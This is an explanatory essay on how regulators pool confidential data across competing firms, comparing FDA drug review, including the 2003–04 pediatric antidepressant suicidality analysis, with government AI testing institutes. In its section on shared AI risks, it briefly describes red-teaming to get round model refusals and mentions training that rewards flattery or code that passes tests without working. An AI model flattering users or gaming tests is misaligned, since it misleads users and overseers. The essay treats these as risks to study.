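# Cross-firm information pooling by regulators in drug approval and AI model testing

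## What is cross-firm pooling, and who could do it for drugs and for AI?

Cross-firm pooling means combining information from several competing firms' products to learn something that none of the firms could learn alone. Competitors seldom do this themselves because the information is usually secret and often commercially valuable. A government body that collects this information from all of them is better placed to do it. The standard example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Rival drug companies send it their test results year after year, and many of those results concern the same illness or the same type of drug.

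Since 2023 several governments have also set up bodies to test advanced AI models. The British and American ones have examined models from several rival companies, in some cases before release. Their position seems similar to the FDA's, but how similar depends on what each body receives, which firms send it, and what the body may do with it afterwards.

### How a drug reaches the FDA

The FDA acquired its power over drugs in stages, mostly after disasters. The AI Now Institute, which has studied the agency for lessons about regulating AI, describes the main ones. In 1938, after a medicine called sulfanilamide elixir poisoned and killed more than a hundred people, including children, Congress barred manufacturers from marketing a drug until they had submitted an application to the FDA proving that it was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects,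 an amendment also required companies to show that their drugs work. Because of these laws, companies produce evidence that a regulator can pool. A company that could sell its drug without evidence would have much less reason to run large trials, and hardly any reason to give the results to the government.

The company that develops a drug and submits it for approval, called the sponsor, designs and pays for the research. After laboratory and animal work, it files a plan for testing the drug in people, which the FDA can block. It then runs clinical trials in stages. Early trials involve few people and mostly concern safe doses. Late trials may involve thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results look good, the sponsor assembles an application containing the trial data and other evidence the FDA will use to decide. For a new drug,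 the application normally includes records on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can redo the sponsor's analysis.

Competitors cannot see this file. Before approval, the FDA normally will not even confirm that an application exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. More becomes public after approval, because amendments that Congress passed in 2007 require the agency to share the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs and require companies to share some of their own data. A rival can therefore read the FDA's review of a drug on the market, but it still cannot get the individual patient records, and it generally learns much less about drugs that failed.

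Inside the agency, the application goes to a review division that covers a group of illnesses. One division reviews psychiatric drugs, for example, and another reviews drugs for diabetes and obesity. A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists assesses the evidence. When another company submits a drug for the same illness, its application goes to the same division, and quite possibly to the same reviewers. This is a sensible way to build medical expertise, and it also lets one group of civil servants read the confidential evidence of many competing companies, which no employee of those companies can do.

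### Frontier models and the institutes that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes these models from conventional tools, which perform a specific task, because they can serve many purposes. The same model may draft a letter, look for flaws in software and advise on a laboratory experiment. This makes it hard to test. A drug's sponsor names an illness and shows that the drug treats it, whereas a developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) cannot list everything people will do with its product.

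Testers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes several kinds. The simplest is an exam, for which the institute keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. It compares models with human experts, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In longer tasks, a model writes out a whole laboratory procedure, which the institute grades on a ten-point scale. In agent tasks, the model works by itself in a simulated setting, such as a practice computer network. In red-teaming, human experts try to get round a model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help.

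Another kind of evaluation is rather like a clinical trial, because it measures people. The institute asked non-experts with a frontier model, and a group with only the internet, to write a procedure for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Testers call this gain "uplift".

An AI testing institute is a government body that runs such evaluations. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. It is a directorate of the government's science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In its first two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s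 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a later note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This last change matches a wider change in official vocabulary. President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial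 intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of America's adversaries and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The last is an odd duty for a body whose findings might count against the firms it tests.

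By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements give it pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its public release). Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024. That sum also covers food, cosmetics, medical devices and veterinary medicines, so the comparison is loose, but the FDA's budget would still be far larger after any plausible adjustment.

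### Three forms of pooling

The most literal way for a regulator to pool information is to merge trial data. In a pooled analysis, it takes patient records from several sponsors' trials, classifies the events in them by a common definition, and runs a single statistical analysis on them all. A careful analyst still compares treated with untreated patients within each trial before combining the differences, because sponsors enroll different sorts of people. The FDA did this in 2004 with trials of antidepressants in children. The analysis may reveal a safety signal, which is evidence of a possible harm strong enough to call for investigation. If all drugs of the same type cause the harm, whoever makes them, it is called a class effect.

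The AI counterpart would be to merge developers' own records, such as internal test results or logs of attempted misuse. In most of the work that AISI and NIST describe, the institutes instead run the tests themselves.

In another form of pooling, a regulator compares products on the same test. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to ABC News. The agency produces its own data, so carmakers don't have to hand over their private research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar when it runs its question sets on one model after another, repeating each task ten times per model unless it notes otherwise. However, it publishes aggregated trends and states that it does not aim to compare particular models or developers. Its own staff can presumably see how each model performed.

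The FDA is the one at a disadvantage here, because sponsors choose most of the details of their own trials, and two rival drugs for the same illness may never be tested in the same trial.

The remaining form of pooling is the experience that staff carry from one firm's product to the next, which leaves no dataset. A reviewer who has read five applications for schizophrenia drugs comes to the sixth with some idea of how many patients usually drop out, which side effects tend to appear late and which statistical choices make a weak result look stronger. The reviewer may not be able to say which earlier application prompted a suspicion. An AI tester who has spent a month defeating one developer's safeguards brings similar experience to the next model. Staff gain this experience with little extra effort through their ordinary work, but it is hard to measure and is lost when they leave. This is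 especially relevant to the American institute, where ABC News reported staff departures, a director hired and fired within days in April 2026, and a successor who resigned after a few months.

### The claim and its conditions

The claim that a regulator can know more than any single firm applies to what can be learned by comparing several firms' products. A harm may be too rare to stand out in one company's trials, and a result may look unremarkable until it is compared with rivals' results. Firms know more about most other things. A drug sponsor knows its own molecule far better than the FDA does, and an AI developer has its training data, its internal experiments and its records of how customers use the model.

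The regulator's knowledge also has to be something the firms could not get for themselves. The more the FDA publishes, the more a sponsor can learn about its competitors from public documents, and the smaller the agency's advantage becomes. The problem is greater in AI, because a developer can usually buy access to a rival's released model and test it right away. An AI testing institute's advantage has to come from access to things rivals cannot buy, such as unreleased models or the versions with weakened safeguards that, according to NIST, developers frequently supply for testing.

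For the claim to hold, and to matter, four conditions have to be met:

- The regulator sees many firms' products.
- What it sees is comparable from one firm to the next.
- It is allowed to use what it learns from one firm when it deals with another.
- It can act on what it finds.

The FDA has better coverage than the AI institutes, which depend on developers' consent, because no sponsor can lawfully sell a new drug without applying to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British law. The number of systems tested suggests that voluntary access has worked fairly well so far. But a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to stop cooperating, and the comparison would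 then lack the model it most needs. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run them. CAISI needed no agreement with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai to assess their open-weight models in 2026.

Comparability is harder to judge from outside. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. The AI Security Institute reported that on one public test of software engineering in late 2024, the best scaffold (software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools or break a task into steps) raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with minimal support. So a gap between two developers' models might reflect the models themselves or the effort testers put into each. Scores are also hard to compare over time. In the same report, the institute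 estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Every model soon passes the old tasks, but testers who write new ones lose the comparison with earlier models.

Whether a regulator may pool firms' information is a legal question with several parts that are easily confused. Much of what firms submit is confidential commercial information, which is business information, including trade secrets, that the law protects from public release. A rule against publishing a firm's data does not by itself determine whether an official may consider those data when reviewing a competitor's file, or require an extra test from the competitor because of them. For the institutes, much also depends on what each developer agreed to when it granted access.

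The condition about action concerns a regulator's powers rather than its knowledge, since a regulator might discover a shared danger and be unable to do anything about it. It matters because a safety finding that changes nothing is of little use, and because firms may be more forthcoming with an agency that can keep their product off the market. The FDA can do that. It can also require changes to a label, up to a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning that a US prescription drug can carry. The institutes can only tell a developer what they found and rely on it to act. This is sometimes enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, and NIST says that its agreements support voluntary product improvements. But neither body can halt a release, and the MPs include that power in their list of gaps.

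The other tool is publicity, which the American centre has been using less. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News, although NIST still lists work in the centre's name, including draft guidance on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. The FDA had a similar problem in 2011, when Kathleen Sebelius, then the health secretary, overruled its decision to make emergency contraception more widely available.

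## Why could a regulator see risks that no single firm can?

Economists who study safety usually start by assuming that a firm knows more about its own risks than any official does. This is one of the main arguments for liability, under which courts make firms pay for the harm they cause. A firm that expects to pay will take precautions suited to its own situation, without any official having to understand that situation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules. The first is who knows more about the risk. The others are whether the firm could afford to pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

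### Dangers that firms have in common

An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts the argument in mathematical form. Each firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h.

Each firm knows h, the harm it would cause in an accident. The regulator knows only how h varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the one that suits a firm of average dangerousness, under which safe firms spend too much on precautions and dangerous firms too little. Liability avoids this problem, but a firm with assets y and a probability q of being sued has to plan for a loss of only q times h, or q times y if the harm exceeds its assets, so it takes too little care.

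Shavell then changes what each side knows. Harm now has two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Only the firm knows h₁, which depends on its own circumstances, and only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for every firm. Firms that guess h₂ too low will be careless even when they expect to pay for every accident. Regulation alone can now also beat liability alone when the common danger is much larger than firms believe. As before, it does better when firms differ little from one another.

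A numerical example shows how much these differences matter. The part of the harm specific to each firm ranges from $0 to $90,000, and the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued. Although the regulator knows the common part exactly, a uniform standard alone does worse than liability alone, presumably because the firm-specific part varies much more than the common part. Combining the two works best if the common part is $10,000 or $20,000. The standard then sets a minimum, and liability makes the more dangerous firms go beyond it. If the common part is zero, it is best to set no standard.

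Cross-firm pooling is one way for a regulator to learn h₂. Shavell doesn't say how the regulator learns it, and suggests only that some medical and epidemiological knowledge is so technical that an authority may understand it better than firms do. The model also assumes that the regulator does not tell firms what it knows, because the information is too complex to convey. If the regulator could publish h₂, firms would know both parts, and binding rules would be justified only by harms that firms cannot pay for or that nobody sues over. The argument from shared dangers therefore supports having a regulator collect information more strongly than it supports having one give orders.

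### Why firms leave this knowledge unproduced

Someone still has to discover the shared danger. *Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski, 2018) describes clinical trial results as public goods, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, and that it is hard to keep others from benefiting. Markets tend to underproduce such goods. Suppose a study of a whole class of drugs would cost $50 million and be worth $20 million to each of eight companies. Together they would gain $160 million, but no company would pay for the study alone, and each would prefer that another did.

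Patents let a company recover the cost of showing that its drug works, since nobody else may sell the drug, but they offer no similar reward for showing that a drug is harmful. The drug's owner has strong reasons not to look for harm. A competitor might gain from the bad news, but so would all the other competitors, without paying for the research. If the harm is a class effect, shared by similar drugs, even this weak motive disappears, because the competitor would be gathering evidence against its own product.

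In the *Yale Law Journal*, Syed distinguishes knowledge of a chemical compound from knowledge of whether it is safe and effective in people, and argues that the industry's economics depend on the second kind. Knowledge about a whole class of compounds is even harder to profit from, because no company owns the class.

Lawsuits don't fill the gap either, because injured patients need evidence that the drug caused their injury, and the company may never have produced any. Eisenberg (2007), in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy*, suggests that manufacturers might reduce their liability "by remaining ignorant". A firm may therefore not know its own risks, contrary to the usual assumption. Often it could learn them only by running an expensive trial that it would rather not run.

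Eisenberg concludes from this that the FDA's purpose is to motivate companies to provide information about drugs, as well as to keep bad ones off the market. Kapczynski defends the same view and uses it to explain why a doctor may prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved, but the company may not advertise it for that use. The company can run a trial of the new use and the doctor usually can't, so the rule puts pressure on the party that can produce the evidence. The rule would make little sense if its only aim were to protect patients.

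Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), is the standard account of how the agency acquired this role. Kapczynski cites it for the claim that FDA officials invented the familiar stages of clinical trials. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give much of the credit to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute. On either account, the FDA made those stages a condition of selling a drug, which influenced what data would later be available to pool.

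A regulator also sees unfavorable trial results that outsiders often don't. Turner and colleagues (2008), whose work Kapczynski describes, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared to be positive. A rival company that read every published trial would still have had a badly biased sample.

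Independent experts can also lack the data they need. The Cochrane group, which reviews medical evidence, came to doubt its own favourable findings on the influenza drug Tamiflu, but the manufacturer, Roche, would not hand over the unpublished data. Cochrane got the data after four years and a public campaign by a medical journal, and then reversed its conclusion.

### Rare harms in small trials

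Suppose 2% of patients on a placebo suffer some harm and a drug raises this to 4%. These rates resemble the ones the FDA found for antidepressants in children. If a company gives the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, it should expect four cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group, a difference nobody would find alarming.

1. The true difference is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02.
2. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the observed difference, is √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100), or about 0.0241. The true difference is therefore only 0.83 standard errors.
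3. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a result as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that point, the observed difference has to exceed its expected value by 1.96 − 0.83 = 1.13 standard errors.
4. Under the normal approximation, this happens about 13% of the time.

With so few cases the approximation is rough, and an exact test would detect the harm less often still.

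If a regulator pools 24 such trials, each group has 2,400 patients. The standard error shrinks by a factor of √24, to about 0.0049, so the true difference is now 4.07 standard errors. The test misses the harm only if the observed difference falls more than 2.11 standard errors below the true difference, so pooling detects the harm about 98% of the time.

If the trials came from eight companies with three each, a company that combined its own three would have about a 30% chance of detecting the harm. To reach 80%, it would need roughly 1,140 patients in each group, as many as in more than eleven trials. A large company could afford this, but it would first have to suspect the harm and want to find out whether it was real.

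A regulator has to pool the results, not just read them all. An official who looked at the 24 trials one at a time would see about three that suggested a harm and 21 that didn't, and might well conclude that the evidence was reassuring.

Access to several companies' trials also helps a regulator identify false alarms. A company that checks its trial for twenty side effects, none of which its drug causes, should expect one to look significant by chance. The regulator can see whether the same side effect appears in a rival's trials of a similar drug.

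The 98% depends on all the drugs causing the harm, however. If only one of the eight companies' drugs causes it, pooling makes the harm harder to detect. The average rate on the drugs across all 24 trials is then 2.25%, against 2% on placebo, and the pooled test finds a difference only about 9% of the time. Analysing only the three trials of the harmful drug would find it 30% of the time.

### When products really differ

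A second calculation shows how much a regulator can learn about a new product from the ones it has already tested. Suppose products' true scores for some hazard vary around a common average with standard deviation t, and the test measures each score with an error of s. The regulator has tested k products and predicts that the next one's score will match their average.

It can be wrong for two reasons. The average of k measured scores will miss the true average, typically by √((t² + s²)/k). The new product will also differ from the true average, typically by t. These errors are independent, so their squares add:

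prediction error = √(t² + (t² + s²)/k)

With a measurement error of s = 4, the results are as follows.

| Products already tested (k) | Error if products are similar (t = 1) | Error if products differ widely (t = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Testing more products removes the error in the average, but it cannot remove the differences between products. The error can never fall below t.

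If the new product's maker tests it once, with the same test, the maker's estimate has an error of 4. Data from ten rival products predict the new product much better than that single test when products are similar (an error of 1.6), but slightly worse when products differ widely (4.4). With an unlimited number of products, the two methods are equally accurate when t equals s.

A regulator will usually have the new product's test result too. If it combines this with the average of ten other products, giving more weight to the more precise figure, its error falls to 1.5 for similar products and 3.0 for dissimilar ones. This beats the maker's own estimate in both cases, but by much more when the products share most of their risk. The advantage is much smaller if the maker has tested its product thoroughly. If the maker had already reduced its error to 1, adding the results of ten similar products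 would lower it only to 0.85, and adding ten dissimilar ones would lower it only to 0.97.

The formula assumes that measurement errors are independent. If every company fails to record the same kind of injury in its trial, adding more trials won't help, and the regulator will get a precise but wrong estimate.

### What the firm knows and what the regulator asks

In the theory of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell summarise, a firm starts with a more precise idea of its product than the regulator has, although both see the results of every experiment. The firm's advantage can be larger in practice, because it may hold some late-stage trial records that the regulator lacks.

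The gap is probably wider in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers have more and earlier information than regulators, and that some of their knowledge is tacit, which makes it hard to share even when the law requires it. An engineer who has watched several training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs without being able to write them down. A developer also has its own pool of information from the models it has already built. Those models probably resemble its next one more closely than a rival's models do, which means a smaller t in the formula.

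Another weakness is that a regulator's files contain data only on questions that somebody chose to study. The best-known case is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. Merck's scientists worried early on that it might affect the heart, but according to Kapczynski, the company designed none of its approval studies to evaluate that risk. The important evidence came later, when Merck sought approval for another use and had to examine serious cardiovascular events under FDA oversight.

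*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, an article in favour of publishing trial data, criticises the FDA for missing risks in data it already held. Later research found signs of Vioxx's danger in data the agency had almost three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug. An FDA official estimated that tens of thousands of people had died. The article also describes how outside reviewers in 2005 noticed an excess cardiovascular risk in muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, that both the agency and its advisory committee had missed. The FDA has the largest known collection of clinical data in the world, but its staff may not have run the analysis that would reveal a particular risk. A single application can be enormous; an Eli Lilly manager told Congress in 2004 that a recent one had come to 417,000 pages.

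Unlike outsiders, the FDA can demand more data. After doubts arose about the diabetes drug Avandia, FDA staff reviewed the adverse event reports by hand, collected further data on hundreds of trial participants, and found deaths that nobody had recorded. I think this power to ask follow-up questions is as important as the archive itself, because without it the regulator has only what each company thought worth measuring.

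*Where Is the Market Failure Argument for the Interventions We Have?* grants that safety information has some of the properties of a public good, but doubts that this can justify the FDA's powers. A writer quoted by Econlib argues that it could justify only a subsidy for producing knowledge. Kapczynski answers that companies would not produce balanced evidence without the threat of a ban. This is convincing for individual drugs, where the company controls the product and runs the trials, but less convincing for shared dangers, because a government could pay for its own research into them. The AI testing institutes are close to what these critics recommend, since taxpayers fund their tests and the institutes have no power to block a product.

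The FDA has also kept much of its knowledge from the firms that could have used it. For decades it kept the letters explaining why it had rejected a drug confidential. The blogger learninghealthadam, in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, points out that rejected applications often raised questions the agency had never considered, and that later developers could have benefited from its answers. CSPI (2026) reports that the FDA began releasing such letters for unapproved products in September 2025, but considers the legal basis for the releases unclear. Some of the regulator's advantage over firms has therefore come from its own secrecy, which Eisenberg criticised in 2007.

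### Which AI risks are developers likely to share?

For AI, the value of pooling depends largely on how much models from different developers differ. Developers build their models in similar ways, which gives some reason to expect similar faults. They generally train a large neural network to predict text, much of it from the same public internet. They then train it further on ratings from people or other models and on tasks that a computer can score.

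Dangerous knowledge is probably the clearest example of a shared risk. Models that learn chemistry and biology from much the same literature, with similar amounts of computing power, are likely to acquire similar abilities. Models are also likely to share faults that come from how their answers are scored in training. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will encourage flattery at any company that relies on such ratings. If a program checks only whether code passes its tests, training may reward code that passes without doing the job. Developers also use broadly similar methods to train models to refuse harmful requests, so a general method of getting round one model's refusals may well work on another's, perhaps with different wording.

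Other risks depend much more on what the individual company does, including which filters it puts around a model, how closely it watches for misuse, how well it protects the computers that store the model, and what tools it lets the model operate. Testing a competitor's product will not reveal a mistake in a single training run, just as it will not reveal a contaminated batch at one drug factory.

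Few companies develop frontier models, because the work takes so much money, computing power and expertise. Pooling can still help with so few, because for similar products the error in the table falls from 4.2 to 2.1 with the first five, and further products reduce it much less. A greater problem is that AI models change quickly. The formula assumes that the next product comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which is reasonable for a sixth drug that works in the same way as the first five. But a model trained with far more computing power may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could, and the earlier models' average score would then understate the danger.

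Drug regulators also have a better idea of what to look for than AI regulators do. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied so extensively that regulators have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. They consider the harms of frontier AI much more uncertain, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could list them all in advance. Pooling information can make a harm easier to detect only after someone has defined it and started counting cases.

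Where developers do share a risk, they have the same reasons as drug companies to underinvest in understanding it. A developer that discovers why a common training method makes models deceptive pays for the research, but its rivals can also use the remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) includes these spillovers among the distortions in the frontier AI industry. It also considers how an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island could damage the reputation that developers share. Each developer has some interest in preventing such an accident, but would bear only part of the harm to the industry if its own model caused one.

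A testing institute can estimate how far a risk is shared by giving several developers' models the same test. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 5, and repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 3. The true differences between models then have a standard deviation of about √(5² − 3²) = 4, so other developers' models would be a poor guide to the next one. This estimate will be rough if the institute tests only a handful of models, and too high if it elicits some models' capabilities more fully than others'.

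## How did the FDA find a suicide risk in children's antidepressant trials?

By 2003 the FDA held 24 trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers, covering nine drugs and more than 4,000 patients. It had most of them because a 1997 law let it give companies extra time without competition if they studied their drugs in children. Thomas Laughren, who led the agency's psychiatric drugs team, explains in *Background Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004) that a company earned this reward by running the agreed studies and submitting them on time, whatever the results. Of the 15 trials in children with major depression, only three showed that the drug worked, and only fluoxetine (Prozac) won approval for that use. Doctors could still prescribe the other drugs to depressed children.

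Psychiatrists had worried for decades that antidepressants might make some patients suicidal early in treatment. One old explanation is that the drugs restore energy before they improve mood. In 1990 a group led by a Harvard psychiatrist described six adults it believed Prozac had made suicidal. Prozac's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, then pooled its own adult trials and found no increase in suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behavior). In 1991 most members of an FDA advisory committee concluded that there was no clear evidence of a risk.

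### Suicide attempts under a vague label

Doctors who run a trial record in their own words what happens to each patient. The company then sorts these notes under standard terms so that it can count similar events together. In April 2002 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sent the FDA results from its pediatric trials of paroxetine (Paxil). It had grouped suicide attempts and other self-injury with various other behavioral events under "emotional lability", so anyone who read only the summary tables could have missed them.

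Andrew Mosholder, the FDA physician who reviewed GSK's submission on paroxetine, counted 11 cases of attempted suicide or self-injury among 470 patients on the drug and four among 387 on placebo (*Clinical Review*, 2002). Adjusted for time on treatment, the rate was 2.3 times higher on paroxetine. But the p-value was 0.15, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if the drug had no effect. Mosholder called the coding of these events potentially confusing and wanted more information, though he saw no need to require further studies from GSK. The FDA asked the company to separate the suicidal events from the rest.

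To find possible suicidal events, GSK searched its records for fragments of words such as "suic", "overdos" and "hang". Its staff then judged some of the cases without knowing who had taken the drug. On 22 May 2003, shortly after informing the British regulator, GSK reported to the FDA an increase in suicidal events on paroxetine that was now statistically significant. Most of the increase came from one depression trial, in which 6.5% of patients on paroxetine and 1.1% on placebo had a possibly suicide-related event. The other two depression trials showed no increase. The British regulator quickly told doctors not to use paroxetine for depression in under-18s, and the FDA gave similar advice in June.

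GSK found the first significant result in its own trials, once it had a reason to look properly. The FDA then pooled trials across firms to find out whether other antidepressants carried the same risk.

The agency already had much of the material, but its reviewers had read the other companies' pediatric submissions over several years without, on the whole, seeing a danger. When staff reread those files in the summer of 2003, knowing what GSK had found, they saw signs of increased risk with more than one other drug. An earlier warning had apparently had no effect. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), a record of a September 2004 hearing, another FDA reviewer had raised the question about pediatric trials of sertraline (Zoloft) in 1996.

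### Eight companies, eight methods

On 22 July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of the other eight drugs to repeat GSK's search. Searching for fragments of words produces many false matches, since "gas" appears in "gastrointestinal" and "cut" in "acute", so somebody has to decide which cases to discard. Lilly's search for fluoxetine found 220 possibly relevant events. The company set aside 176 as obviously unrelated and eventually counted 17.

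All the answers had arrived by late September, and Laughren describes how much they differed. Most companies had discarded every event coded as an accidental injury without looking at it again. In one of these events, a child had stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil during a test. This may have been an accident, but the FDA had no way to tell. At least one company had selected some cases while knowing which patients were on the drug. Some companies had classified nearly everything they found as a suicide attempt, including cases with too little information to support that. For one drug, the FDA had found a strong signal in the original submission, but the company's new analysis showed only a weak one.

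Laughren partly blamed the FDA, whose instructions had not been detailed enough. The agency had data from every company but could not compare them.

Senior officials had met on 16 September and agreed on two remedies. Outside experts would reclassify the events without knowing who had received the drug, and the FDA would obtain data on each patient. A company's summary table gave only the number of events and the number of patients, or their total time on treatment. The new datasets had one row for each patient, with details such as age, sex, dose, severity of depression and any earlier suicide attempt. These details mattered because a drug group might, by chance, contain more patients who were already at high risk. In one European trial of citalopram (Celexa), 11 of the 16 patients on the drug who had suicide-related events had a history of suicidality.

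The FDA asked for these datasets in October. In November it sent all the companies stricter instructions for finding cases. The companies now had to account for the events they excluded and send written descriptions of apparent accidents and of every serious adverse event, suicidal or not.

Experts brought together by Columbia University reclassified the events. The FDA had considered doing this itself, but its staff lacked expertise in suicidality, and many who might have helped had already seen the cases. Under the plan, a separate group would first remove anything from the descriptions that might bias the experts. Specialists in adolescent suicidality from several universities would then place each event in an agreed category.

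But they could classify only what the trial doctors had written down. The doctors had relied partly on general questions, such as how things had been since the last visit, and teenagers often conceal suicidal thoughts. The search could also miss an event if the doctor had described it in unexpected words and had not considered it serious. Laughren wrote that the only sure method would have been for experts to read the case report forms of all the patients, more than 4,000, which wasn't feasible.

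### Mosholder's earlier analysis

Mosholder had meanwhile moved to the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, where he analysed the companies' first set of answers without waiting for Columbia. *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (Mosholder, 2004) covers 22 trials with 4,250 patients. It reports suicide-related events in 74 of 2,298 patients on a drug (3.2%) and 34 of 1,952 on placebo (1.7%).

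The table gives his rate ratios, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. He compared patients on the drug with those on placebo within each trial, then combined the results. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with the drug having no effect on the rate of events.

| Drug | Trials | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine (Effexor) | 4 | 3.33 | 1.08–10.33 |
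| Paroxetine (Paxil) | 5 | 2.69 | 1.20–6.00 |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 2 | 2.03 | 0.51–8.16 |
| Citalopram (Celexa) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.66–3.00 |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.34–2.30 |
| Mirtazapine (Remeron) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.007–41.45 |
| All drugs | 21 | 1.86 | 1.25–2.78 |

The total also includes three trials of nefazodone and fluvoxamine, which have no ratios of their own because no one on placebo had an event. It excludes the one bupropion trial, in which the search found no events.

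Only two trials, one of paroxetine and one of venlafaxine, had statistically significant results on their own. The makers of sertraline and citalopram could fairly have called their own results inconclusive, as is expected with a few trials of a rare harm. The combined result was much harder to dismiss. In the depression trials, Mosholder estimated about one extra serious suicide-related event for every 12 years of treatment, summed across patients.

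He did not think reclassification would change the basic result, because random mistakes in sorting events usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients with suicidal events from 2% to 4%, and analysts wrongly count accidents in another 2% of each group. The rates become 6% on the drug and 4% on placebo, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The mistakes could create a false signal only if they affected the drug group more than the placebo group.

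Laughren was less sure about the direction of the errors, at least for events that doctors had failed to ask about properly. For example, patients with more side effects might talk to trial staff more often and so have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Columbia's experts couldn't correct for this either, because it would affect what the doctors recorded in the first place.

### The dispute inside the FDA

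Mosholder was due to present his findings to an advisory committee on 2 February 2004. About four weeks earlier, Russell Katz, who headed the division responsible for psychiatric drugs, told him that someone else would present the trial data because Mosholder's view of them differed from the division's. The San Francisco Chronicle reported this the day before the meeting, and agents from the FDA's internal affairs office later interviewed Mosholder about the leak. He denied being the source.

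At the meeting he spoke instead about reports that doctors and patients send in once a drug is on the market. According to his testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, a supervisor had told him to prepare a few remarks on his trial analysis in case a committee member at the meeting asked about it, but nobody did.

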